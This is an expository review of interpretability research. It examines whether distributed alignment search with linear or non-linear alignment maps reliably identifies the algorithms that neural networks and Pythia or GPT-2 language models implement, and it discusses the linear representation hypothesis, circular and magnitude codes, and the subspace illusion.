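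Sutter and colleagues then varied the complexity of the map and how much the network had been trained. In the first layer of networks with random weights, their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, where chance is about 50%. Simpler maps also gradually scored higher as the network was trained. In untrained networks, later layers were easier to match than earlier ones, perhaps because fewer random layers remained between the map and the output.

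### Networks trained to follow a known algorithm

In the experiments so far, nobody knew for certain which algorithm the network used. Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to follow a particular algorithm and checked whether DAS could identify it. The task involves six objects, a to f, and the answer is True if

(a = b and c = d) or (c = d and e = f).

The And-Or-And algorithm computes the two bracketed conditions and stores both. And-Or uses the equivalent formula "c = d and (a = b or e = f)", storing whether c = d and whether at least one of the other two pairs is equal.

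To make a network follow And-Or-And, the researchers assigned 12 neurons in the second layer to each of the algorithm's two variables. They often replaced the activations of one or both groups with those from other inputs while training the network to give the output that And-Or-And predicts. They used the same method to train other networks to follow And-Or. They then froze the weights and tested both algorithms on each kind of network.

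With the identity and linear maps, the test identified the right algorithm. Networks trained on And-Or-And matched that algorithm perfectly in the second layer, while And-Or scored about 0.75. Networks trained on And-Or matched that algorithm perfectly, while And-Or-And scored about 0.65. With a ten-layer RevNet, the difference almost vanished for networks trained on And-Or-And, and both algorithms had perfect scores for networks trained on And-Or.

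A single swap shows how different the two algorithms are. Suppose that in the base input only c and d are equal, and in the source only a and b are. Both of And-Or-And's variables are False on both inputs, so swapping either of them leaves the answer False. But under And-Or, the swap combines "c = d" from the base with "a = b or e = f" from the source, so the predicted answer is True. If the second layer held only And-Or-And's two variables, the two inputs would have identical hidden states there, and no map could produce this result. The RevNet must therefore use other differences between the hidden states, which the network retains even though And-Or-And doesn't need them.

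These results are the most direct evidence that flexible maps can mislead, because the network does the task almost perfectly and a wrong algorithm still fits the network about as well as the right one. With a random network, a researcher would at least notice that the network cannot do the task.

When Sutter and colleagues trained networks on the task alone, which algorithm scored higher seemed to depend on the alignment map. And-Or scored higher with the linear map, especially in later layers, where And-Or-And fell towards 0.5. With a one-layer RevNet, And-Or-And reached a near-perfect score at a width of only four units, but And-Or never reached a perfect score in the second layer at any width they tried. They hypothesise that the networks may first encode And-Or-And's variables simply and later move to a non-linear encoding. If so, the linear map gives the wrong algorithm the higher score.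 The ten-layer RevNet can't show which algorithm is right, because both score almost perfectly with it.

### Language models

Sutter and colleagues also tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models released with checkpoints from many stages of training. The task was indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Juana. Only the two names count as possible answers, so guessing is right about half the time.

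The algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person introduced, then names the other person. If we copy this value from a source prompt into a base prompt, the model should name the second person in the base when the source's giver was introduced first, and the first person when the source's giver was introduced second. The researchers intervened on half the coordinates of the middle layer and trained each map on two passes through a million interventions.

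The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task and those with 31 million and 70 million did not, but a non-linear map could align the algorithm with models of every size. Sutter and colleagues report an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. The two smallest models had a lower IIA after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of such small models come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes the information in them harder to extract. These results make IIA under a flexible map a poor guide to what a model has learned.

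The largest model's checkpoints show how the result depends on the alignment map. The model began to improve at the task only around training step 3,000.

| Map | IIA on the 410-million-parameter model during training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every checkpoint, including random weights |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
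| Linear | Rises with the model's own accuracy and comes close to perfect only at the end |

The dip at step 1,000 may come from a phase in which the model's predictions depend mostly on how common each word is and little on the prompt. The hidden state would then have little effect on the output, which would limit how much interventions through the map could change it.

The linear map behaves most like a measure of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot formalise the intuition. A map that tracks accuracy could still miss variables that the model encodes non-linearly. Even the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that this map too can supply part of the solution.

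Sutter and colleagues repeated some of the tests on five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random seed, to check that the results were not specific to one training run. The main pattern held, with two exceptions. One version never learned the task, and another learned it but could not be aligned even with a complex map. They attribute the second failure to poor training of the map, since they lacked the computing resources for extensive tuning.

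That explanation is plausible, because training these maps was erratic. IIA often stayed low for a long time and then jumped. For the smallest model with random weights, the error barely changed between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then dropped suddenly. The run lasted about 7,800 steps, so if the researchers had stopped it a quarter earlier, they would have recorded a failure. Failing to find a map is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

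### How a network that fails the task can score 100%

A network that can't do a task can still match an algorithm that can, probably because trained maps use the same freedom as the map in the proof, which barely depends on the network's ordinary answers. Even a random network outputs one name for some hidden states and the other name for others, so the map only needs to compute the right answer and select a hidden state that produces it. The map can learn to do this because DAS trains it on the algorithm's answers, which are the right answers to the task.

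The scores support this explanation. Suppose the swapped coordinates held only the fact the algorithm stores, which is whether the giver comes first or second. If this fact were the same in the source and the base, the swap would change nothing, and the network would give its ordinary answer, which is right about half the time for a random network. If the source and base agree in half of all pairs, these pairs alone would make the network wrong on about a quarter of all swaps, so IIA couldn't exceed about 75%. A score near 100% therefore implies that the swapped coordinates carry additional information, and that the map uses it to correct the network's answers.

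The same reasoning applies to random networks on hierarchical equality. If the coordinates held only the two equalities, and these were independent in the source and base, then 5 in 12 swaps would change nothing. The network would get about half of those wrong, which would limit IIA to about 79%. The best map scored slightly higher.

An exact abstraction also requires the network to give the right answers without intervention, so a researcher can rule out networks that fail the task by checking their ordinary accuracy. This check would not have ruled out the networks trained on And-Or-And or And-Or, which were more than 99.9% accurate.

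The trained maps scored highly on prompts that were not in their training data, so they must have learned some general rule, unlike the map in the proof, which lists the right result for every possible swap. But the map for the random 410-million-parameter model failed when the test prompts contained new names.

### The algorithm that no map matched

One result seems to contradict the theorem, which implies that a perfect map should exist. On the hierarchical equality task, the algorithm that stores the first object, w, and does all the comparisons at the end had an IIA of about 50% with all three kinds of map.

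Sutter and colleagues considered whether the trained network violated one of the theorem's assumptions, but the search for collisions described above found none. They also measured IIA on the training data, where a map can succeed by memorising. IIA never exceeded 0.55 with the usual 1,280,000 training interventions, but rose above 0.99 with only 1,000. They concluded that the information was present but that the RevNet probably lacked the capacity to fit such a complicated function.

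A rough count of how much the map can store helps explain the difference between the two results. If F and G each have one hidden layer of 16 units, a ten-layer RevNet has about 5,600 adjustable numbers, which hold about 180,000 bits at 32 bits each. That is more than enough to memorise 1,000 yes-or-no answers but far too little for 1,280,000 unrelated ones, so the map can succeed on the larger set only by finding a rule.

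The rule for this algorithm is hard because the map has to recover w from the source's hidden state and x from the base's, and decide whether the two are equal. But the trained network preserves these details only as the very small differences described earlier. The other two algorithms need only the values of the equalities, which are easier to extract. Sutter and colleagues could partly match the algorithm that stores w, especially in the third layer, during the first half of a shorter training run, but less well during the second half. This may be because the network had not yet compressed the details as much early in training.

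The map may instead have failed because it was trained too briefly, rather than because it had too little capacity. The researchers stopped training a map on this task after five passes through the data (1,000 steps) without improvement. In the language model experiment, the error stayed flat for about 2,000 steps before it dropped. The two cases are not strictly comparable, because each step on hierarchical equality used 25 times as many interventions. Training larger RevNets for longer would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Until then, the score of 50% means only that this map, trained in this way, did not find a match. It is not evidence that a non-linear test can reject a wrong algorithm.

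## The case for linear alignment maps, and the evidence on how networks encode information

In the experiments described so far, the linear map was more informative than the flexible ones. It distinguished networks trained on And-Or-And from those trained on And-Or, and in Pythia its IIA rose as the model learned the task. But a linear map can isolate a variable only if the network encodes that variable in its own linear subspace. The evidence that networks do this is strong for some variables and weak or negative for others.

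### Why networks might store variables linearly

The main theoretical reason to expect linear encoding is that it makes a variable easy to use. Most layers begin by multiplying the hidden state h by a matrix, so each neuron first computes a weighted sum w·h. Suppose a variable with value z contributes zv to the hidden state, where v is a fixed direction. The weighted sum then contains the term z(w·v), and any neuron whose weights point partly along v can respond to z immediately. If the network stored z along a curve, some neurons would have to recover z before others could use it this way.

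Linear encoding also lets many variables share one hidden state. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more than hundreds of nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose the hidden state h is a sum z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …, where each direction has length 1 and the dot product of any two has absolute value at most δ. The dot product of h with v₁ is then z₁ plus an error. If k other variables are active and each has absolute value at most 1, the error is at most kδ, which is small as long as few variables are active at once. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues popularised this idea, called superposition, and the term "linear representation hypothesis".

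These arguments suggest a tendency but don't prove one. Layers also contain non-linear activation functions, so a network can decode a curve if it uses some extra neurons. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea that networks favor information that takes little computation to retrieve as largely speculative.

Another advantage of linear maps, regardless of how networks store information, is that they can do very little computation themselves. A linear map couldn't make the XOR network behave like an algorithm the network didn't implement, and it couldn't compare two equalities in place of the third layer of the hierarchical equality network. Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe for the same reason in 2019, when they recovered distances in the grammatical structure of sentences. Lee and colleagues explain that the restriction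 was meant to stop the probe from learning to parse sentences itself.

A high IIA under a linear map is fairly good evidence that the network, rather than the map, does most of the computation, at least if the network is not so large that a search for a map finds accidental structure. A low IIA is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may be wrong or the network may store the right variables in a form that a linear map can't isolate.

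### Steering and erasure

Much of the practical evidence for linearity comes from editing hidden states. Steering adds a fixed vector to a hidden state to change the output, while erasure removes the hidden state's component along a given direction. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of these methods, bases them on the view that many high-level features are approximately linear.

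Lee and colleagues list many successes, including steering the sentiment of text and making it less toxic. Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write more about the bridge. Several studies found that steering works best in the middle layers, and one, on traits such as sycophancy and refusal, got its best results at layer 15 of 28. Probes give similar results. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separates true from false statements across a range of topics.

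Arditi and colleagues used the same vector for both steering and erasure to control whether a model refuses requests. The vector was the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of prompts. Adding it and removing its direction both worked. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that these results support slightly different claims, because the vector's length matters when researchers add it, but only its direction matters when they remove it.

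Neither result requires as much as a successful interchange intervention, which must also leave the base input's other variables unchanged. Steering can succeed even if the vector changes other things, as long as the output moves in the intended direction. Many steering experiments also contrast only two values, such as positive and negative sentiment. Two points always lie on a straight line, so researchers need variables with at least three values to tell whether the encoding is straight or curved.

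### What the linear identifiability theorems show

Several theorems explain why linear structure appears near a model's output. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies models in which the probability of an output y for an input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). In a language model, f(x) is the last hidden state and g(y) is a learned vector for the token y. Suppose that another model, with functions f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities, and that both models' hidden states have M entries. The proof that the hidden states are related linearly has three steps.

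1. For any two tokens y₁ and y₂, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models. Taking logarithms gives (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x).
2. Choose M pairs of tokens and write the difference vectors as the columns of two matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations together say that Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
3. If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same matrix for every input.

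The assumption that suitable pairs exist is called the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, which is easy to satisfy with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. They measured how well a linear transformation could match the hidden states of each pair of models. The match was much closer in the last layer than in the three earlier layers they tried. The test is only approximate because models of different sizes don't give identical probabilities, but the difference between layers is consistent with the theorem.

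The theorem doesn't show that any particular variable is represented linearly. A matrix keeps straight lines straight and curves curved, so if one model stores a variable along a curve, an equivalent model does too. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise for questions added to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if an affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns the last hidden state for the text alone into the one for the text plus the question, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. The paper proves that if one model has this property, so does every model with the same output probabilities, provided that the relevant directions lie in the part of the hidden state that affects the output.

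Their theorem doesn't need the diversity condition and allows the two models to have hidden states of different sizes. But outside the part of the hidden states that affects the output, equivalent models can differ in any way, including non-linearly. The models must also share a vocabulary and give exactly the same probabilities, whereas the probabilities of trained models match only approximately.

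Marconato and colleagues also show where some of the linear structure comes from. The difference between a model's vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest" (again, in the directions that affect the output) exactly when

log [p(easy) / p(easiest)] = β log [p(lucky) / p(luckiest)]

after every possible text, with the same non-zero number β each time. So the parallel directions reflect a regularity in the probabilities themselves. If human writing has this regularity, a model that predicts it well will have nearly parallel vectors.

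Park and colleagues give the best-known account of the geometry of linear concepts. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", and ask whether all the pairs share a direction, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. They link these three ideas with a "causal inner product", which defines angles so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles.

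*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the construction, which subtracts a constant vector from each token vector, multiplies the result by an invertible matrix A, and multiplies the last hidden states by the transpose of A⁻¹. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, and subtracting the constant changes every token's score by the same amount, so the output probabilities stay the same. Ordinary dot products in the new coordinates serve as the causal inner product.

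Park and colleagues found linear representations in the last layer of LLaMA-2 7B for gender, translation and the relation between countries and capitals, but not for the relation between parts and wholes. Later work weakened the evidence about right angles between concepts. Golechha and Nandi, cited by Lee and colleagues, observed that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in a space with so many dimensions.

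*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) tries to explain why such directions arise. Its theory assumes that hidden binary variables generate text. According to Lee and colleagues, it shows that under this assumption the usual training objective promotes linear structure in the last hidden state.

These results concern only the last layer, because they depend on the dot product between the hidden state and the token vectors. No similar result holds for middle layers. Suppose we transform a middle layer's hidden states with an invertible nonlinear function ψ and replace the next layer with one that first undoes ψ. The outputs don't change, but a variable that lay along a line may now lie along a curve. A standard layer may be unable to undo some functions ψ exactly, so the architecture probably rules out many of these changes. But the theorems don't address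 the limits of the architecture, and a researcher who uses DAS on a middle layer can't rely on them.

They don't fully justify orthogonal maps in the last layer either. Suppose an orthogonal projection P isolates a variable in one model, and an equivalent model has hidden states Ah where the first has h. The corresponding projection in the second model is APA⁻¹, which needn't be orthogonal. An orthogonal map might therefore succeed on one model and fail on another that gives identical outputs. Yao and colleagues argue more generally that if a quantity changes when a network's weights change but its function doesn't, the quantity describes the choice of weights and not the function.

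The experimental evidence doesn't closely match the theory. Lee and colleagues note that linear probes and linear steering usually work best in the middle layers, which no theorem predicts, and that reports of non-linear encoding most often concern the last layer. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known challenge to linearity concerns the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors into clusters, then looked for clusters whose activity no rotation could split into two features that are either independent or never active together.

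GPT-2's representations of the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 clusters in the test. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues then asked whether models use the circles. They gave three models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months.

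| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't answer the questions, so the presence of circles doesn't show that a model can calculate with them. For the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear probe to find each day's position on a circle. They then moved the hidden state to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state at that word.

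The result shows that the position on the circle carries most of the information these models need about the starting day. The experiment is a less strict test than an interchange intervention, because averaging the rest of the hidden state removes any other variables instead of testing whether the swap leaves them unchanged. It also doesn't show how the models do the addition. *Spokes, not a Ring*, a 2026 paper by Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, cites recent work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama represents such concepts on a circle but uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about them.

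### Why a circle is compatible with a linear map

A variable encoded on a circle is a counterexample to the claim that every variable has a single direction, but it is consistent with every variable having a linear subspace. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43). Copying only the first coordinate from Thursday to Monday gives (−0.90, 0), which is inside the circle and halfway between Thursday and Friday. Copying both coordinates gives Thursday exactly. An orthogonal map that assigns two coordinates to the day can therefore swap the day perfectly, as long as nothing else varies in that plane.

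Engels and colleagues say that an early draft of their paper prompted a discussion of this point, including a 2024 note by Olah. The discussion led to agreement that the linear representation hypothesis had combined the claim that every feature lies along a line with the claim that a hidden state is a simple sum of a few features. The circles contradict the first claim but are consistent with the second. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Yao and colleagues agree that a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional.

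The claim about sums is the one that matters for causal abstraction, because a linear swap works the same way whether the values form a line, a circle or a more complicated shape within their subspace. However, the researcher must choose the subspace's dimension before running DAS, and choosing a single dimension would make a circular variable appear absent.

The same reasoning applies to numbers. Lee and colleagues report that Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged in a spiral, or helix, when GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B add two-digit numbers. A simple helix places the number n at

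(n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

where T is the length of one turn. With T = 10, the last two coordinates depend only on the final digit, while the first coordinate gives the overall size. The whole helix fits in three dimensions, and a linear map that swaps all three replaces the number completely.

Studies of production models have also found curved structures. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, use manifolds (smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents) to analyse a counting task. Whether a linear map would work for such a manifold depends on whether it has a subspace to itself or shares its dimensions with other variables the model uses.

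### A closer look at the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the hidden state slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle of days might represent continuous time. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the points between the days represent anything, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with further experiments on Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

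They moved the hidden state around the circle at layer 2 in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. A step had little effect near each of the seven days and a much larger effect between days. The model seemed to treat the circle as seven separate states.

Clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3° around the circle, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" did. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model does represent the time of day, but in a different direction from the day of the week. A linear push can change it, which adds to the evidence for linearity even though the paper is about a well-known curved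 representation.

Other results in the paper suggest that a linear swap of the whole plane between two different texts might copy some of the source's context along with its day. Gupta and colleagues collected about 50,000 short excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. The preceding text shifted hidden states within the plane by an average of 0.65 times the circle's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of the shift was the same for all seven days. When they replaced the final day with each of the others and subtracted the average over the seven versions, the spread fell to 0.23.

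Hidden states also moved towards the centre of the circle as two days became more equally likely, in prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt was certain. The angle therefore represents the day, and the distance from the centre reflects how certain it is. Swapping both coordinates would transfer both the day and the certainty, and no one-dimensional subspace of the plane contains the angle alone. To change only the day, a map would need something like polar coordinates, which are non-linear.

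This suggests that linear maps can fail but doesn't demonstrate it. Gupta and colleagues observed the change in distance but didn't test whether the model uses it, and the model may also store certainty in another direction. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a meaningful state, and that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete.

### Magnitude codes

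Linear maps face a more serious problem when two variables share the same directions and differ only in scale. Lee and colleagues cite 2024 research by Csordás and colleagues on gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time. These networks encode a token's position as distance from the centre, in concentric layers like an onion's, so there is no separate direction for each position.

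An example shows why a linear map can fail on this kind of code. Suppose a network stores two bits, a and b, as the single number 2a + b. The hidden state is (2a + b, 0), and the later layers round the first entry to the nearest whole number to recover both bits. We want to combine the value of a from the source input with the value of b from the base input.

Changing either a or b moves the hidden state along the first axis. The projection P would have to preserve movement along this axis to transfer a and remove the same movement to leave b alone, which no matrix can do.

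As in the XOR network, the first entry after a linear swap is w times the source's value plus 1 − w times the base's, with w between 0 and 1. To see how this affects IIA, suppose the base is a = 1, b = 1, which the network stores as 3.

- If the source is a = 1, b = 0, stored as 2, the swap should leave the base at 3. The result is 3 − w, which rounds to 3 only if w is below 1/2.
- If the source is a = 0, b = 1, stored as 1, the swap should give 1. The result is 3 − 2w, which rounds to 1 only if w is above 3/4.

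No value of w satisfies both conditions. Over all 16 combinations of source and base, the best possible score is 10, which occurs when w is between 3/4 and 5/6. Adding neurons that the later layers ignore wouldn't help. Yet the network stores a and uses it.

A linear probe would also mislead researchers here. It could read the bit a with perfect accuracy, because a is 1 exactly when the stored number exceeds 1.5, but being able to read a variable linearly doesn't mean being able to swap it linearly.

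A non-linear alignment map can send the four hidden states to the four pairs (a, b). Swapping the first coordinate then gives the right answer in all 16 cases. Unlike with the maps in the triviality proof, the swap never creates an intervention-only state, because combining a from one input with b from another always gives the hidden state of some input. The map's score therefore comes from how the network ordinarily works. A rule that excludes all non-linear maps would exclude some correct explanations along with the trivial ones.

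The table compares the encodings discussed here. It assumes that no other variable shares the subspace, except in the last row.

| Encoding | Reported example | What a linear map needs to swap the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Sentiment of a text | One dimension |
| Circle | Days of the week | Two dimensions |
| Simple helix | Numbers in addition | Three dimensions |
| Magnitude code with shared directions | Token position in GRUs | May be impossible in any number of dimensions |

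It is unclear how common magnitude codes are in language models. The clearest example comes from recurrent networks, but most current language models are transformers. Transformers can attend to earlier tokens directly, so they may rely less on packing a whole sequence into one hidden state. The change in certainty around the weekday circle suggests that transformers may also use distance from a centre, but nobody has shown this with interventions.

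### Linearity as a general rule and as a working assumption

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent only some features this way. Circular and concentric codes refute the strong hypothesis. The weak one is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the features they meant. A linear method that works for one feature also may not work for another. Adding and subtracting vectors from GloVe, an early set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of one set of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", but fewer than 30% of a larger and more varied set.

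A more useful claim for causal abstraction would be that every variable a network uses has its own linear subspace, of whatever dimension. Circles and helices don't contradict this, but magnitude codes do. Research on factual relations also suggests that linearity has limits in transformers. Merullo and colleagues tested whether an affine function could turn a model's hidden state for a subject into the hidden state for a related object. It worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings such as companies and their chief executives. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier research had found the same contrast even though models had learned both kinds of relation well. This doesn't refute the broader claim, because a single affine function from subject to object is a stronger requirement than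 a linear subspace for one variable. But it suggests that how a model stores a fact may depend on how often the fact appeared in training.

An encoding can look non-linear only because the researcher chose the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of Othello games. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to tell black stones from white ones, accuracy was only 62–75%. It reached 99% when they instead trained the probes to tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and which colour is about to move. Recovering the colour means comparing the two, which a weighted sum cannot do.

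After a linear test fails, it therefore makes sense to try other variables and more dimensions before concluding that the encoding is non-linear. But there must be a limit, because a researcher who can redefine the variable after every failure will never find evidence against linearity. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a representation is linear should name the model, layer, feature and data, and state whether the model uses the feature or whether it is merely readable from the hidden state.

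On that standard, linearity is a reasonable working assumption for a particular variable in a particular layer, and DAS with an orthogonal map is one way to test it. A high IIA on held-out inputs supports the assumption and the proposed algorithm together. A low IIA counts against the combination but doesn't show which part is wrong. The evidence does not justify assuming linearity everywhere, so the failure of linear maps to find a variable doesn't show that the network lacks it.

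## Whether linear maps single out one explanation

Allowing only linear maps blocks the triviality proof, as Sutter and colleagues note, but it doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Researchers using only linear maps or groups of neurons have found directions that change a network's output even though the network may not normally use them. They have also found several algorithms that pass the same test on one network.

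A linear swap moves the base's hidden state by PΔ, where Δ = h_source − h_base. The part of Δ that P keeps is at right angles to the part it removes, so the new state always lies on the sphere that has the base and the source at opposite ends of a diameter. Linear maps therefore allow less freedom than the map in the triviality proof, which can send a swapped state almost anywhere. The same P must also work for every pair of inputs.

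For a single pair, though, a suitable direction leads to any given point on the sphere, including points far from the line between the two hidden states. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, some of those points may activate pathways that ordinary inputs do not use.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such a pathway can mislead researchers. For a swap along one direction to change the output, the base and source must differ along that direction, and the later layers must respond to it. The problem arises when two unrelated directions each meet one of these conditions:

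- A disconnected direction carries the variable, but the later layers ignore it.
- A dormant direction can change the output, but it has the same value on all ordinary inputs.

Swapping along either direction alone does nothing. Now take the direction v halfway between them, which is their sum divided by √2.

1. Suppose that the base and source differ by δ along the disconnected direction. They don't differ along the dormant one, so they differ by δ/√2 along v.
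2. The swap adds δ/√2 times v to the base's hidden state. This moves it by δ/2 along the disconnected direction and δ/2 along the dormant one.
3. The later layers ignore the first movement but respond to the second, so the output changes.

The inputs differ along one direction, while the swap affects the output through the other. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the swap seems to reveal a variable that the network uses, but it may have created a new route to the output.

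Their toy network takes one number x, has the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output is always x. The obvious explanation is that the third entry carries x to the output, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. The table shows the results for a base of 1 and a source of 5.

| Direction swapped | Hidden state after the swap | Output |
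|---|---|---|
| First entry | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last two swaps give the source's value for every base and source, so both directions have an IIA of 100%. We can't reject the halfway direction for creating a state that only interventions produce, because no input produces (1, 0, 5) either.

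Makelov and colleagues also show that the two directions can exchange roles. Under a suitable rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates, the halfway direction becomes a single coordinate that carries x to the output, and of the other two coordinates, one is disconnected and one is dormant. Preferring the third entry therefore means treating the original neurons as special, which the linear representation hypothesis doesn't do. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, but argue that it is meaningful in language models, whose separate components seem to do different jobs.

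### The illusion in GPT-2

To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task in which a model must name the recipient of a gift. Wang and colleagues had already found that in GPT-2 Small, a few attention heads, which move information between token positions, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name.

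The signal travels through the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The layer 8 MLP, a small feed-forward network within that transformer layer, is between the two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little to the task.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position of the names in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later components. This part is easy to identify for the MLP, because its output matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. For the residual stream, they removed the part that has no effect on where the three main name-copying heads attend.

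The table gives two measures of success. The first is the percentage by which the swap reduces the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. At 100%, the model's output favors neither name on average, and above 100% it favors the wrong one. The second is IIA, which here is the share of swaps after which the model outputs the wrong name, as the algorithm predicts.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | IIA |
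|---|---|---|
| All activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without the ignored part, and swapping the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The direction in the residual stream depends much less on the part they removed. It also closely resembles a direction they calculated without DAS, by finding the change to the residual stream that would most shift the attention of the name-copying heads. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

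Using more dimensions didn't solve the problem. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the preference by 62%. The reduction fell to 17% when the researchers swapped the ignored and used parts of the subspace's directions separately, so that a difference in one part could no longer cause movement in the other. Swapping the parts separately made little difference in the residual stream.

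They also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights of a similar scale to the real ones, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the model's preference even more than the original direction had. The success of the original direction is therefore weak evidence that training gave this MLP any role in the task.

Makelov and colleagues expect the same problem in many MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such an MLP receives the signal passed between them, so its activations usually differ with the variable, including in dimensions that its output matrix ignores. The matrix can produce any vector in the residual stream, so some direction in the MLP affects the later components. Combining that direction with an ignored one that differs with the variable gives an illusory direction.

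They found a stronger version of the effect in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. Swapping activations along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when the ignored part of the direction was removed. They also proved that for any such swap, a simple edit to the MLP's output matrix has the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. This could explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. Changing a fact in one layer is therefore poor evidence that the fact is stored there.

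### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that these directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They see no reason why a genuine representation should avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore. Different inputs will usually change a hidden state along some of those dimensions, because nothing prevents it.

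To support this, they apply Makelov and colleagues' test to the third entry of the toy network, which everyone takes to be genuine. The output depends only on the hidden state's component along (0, 2, 1), so removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along this shorter vector gives an output of only 1.8, which loses 80% of the effect. The test seems to reject a correct explanation.

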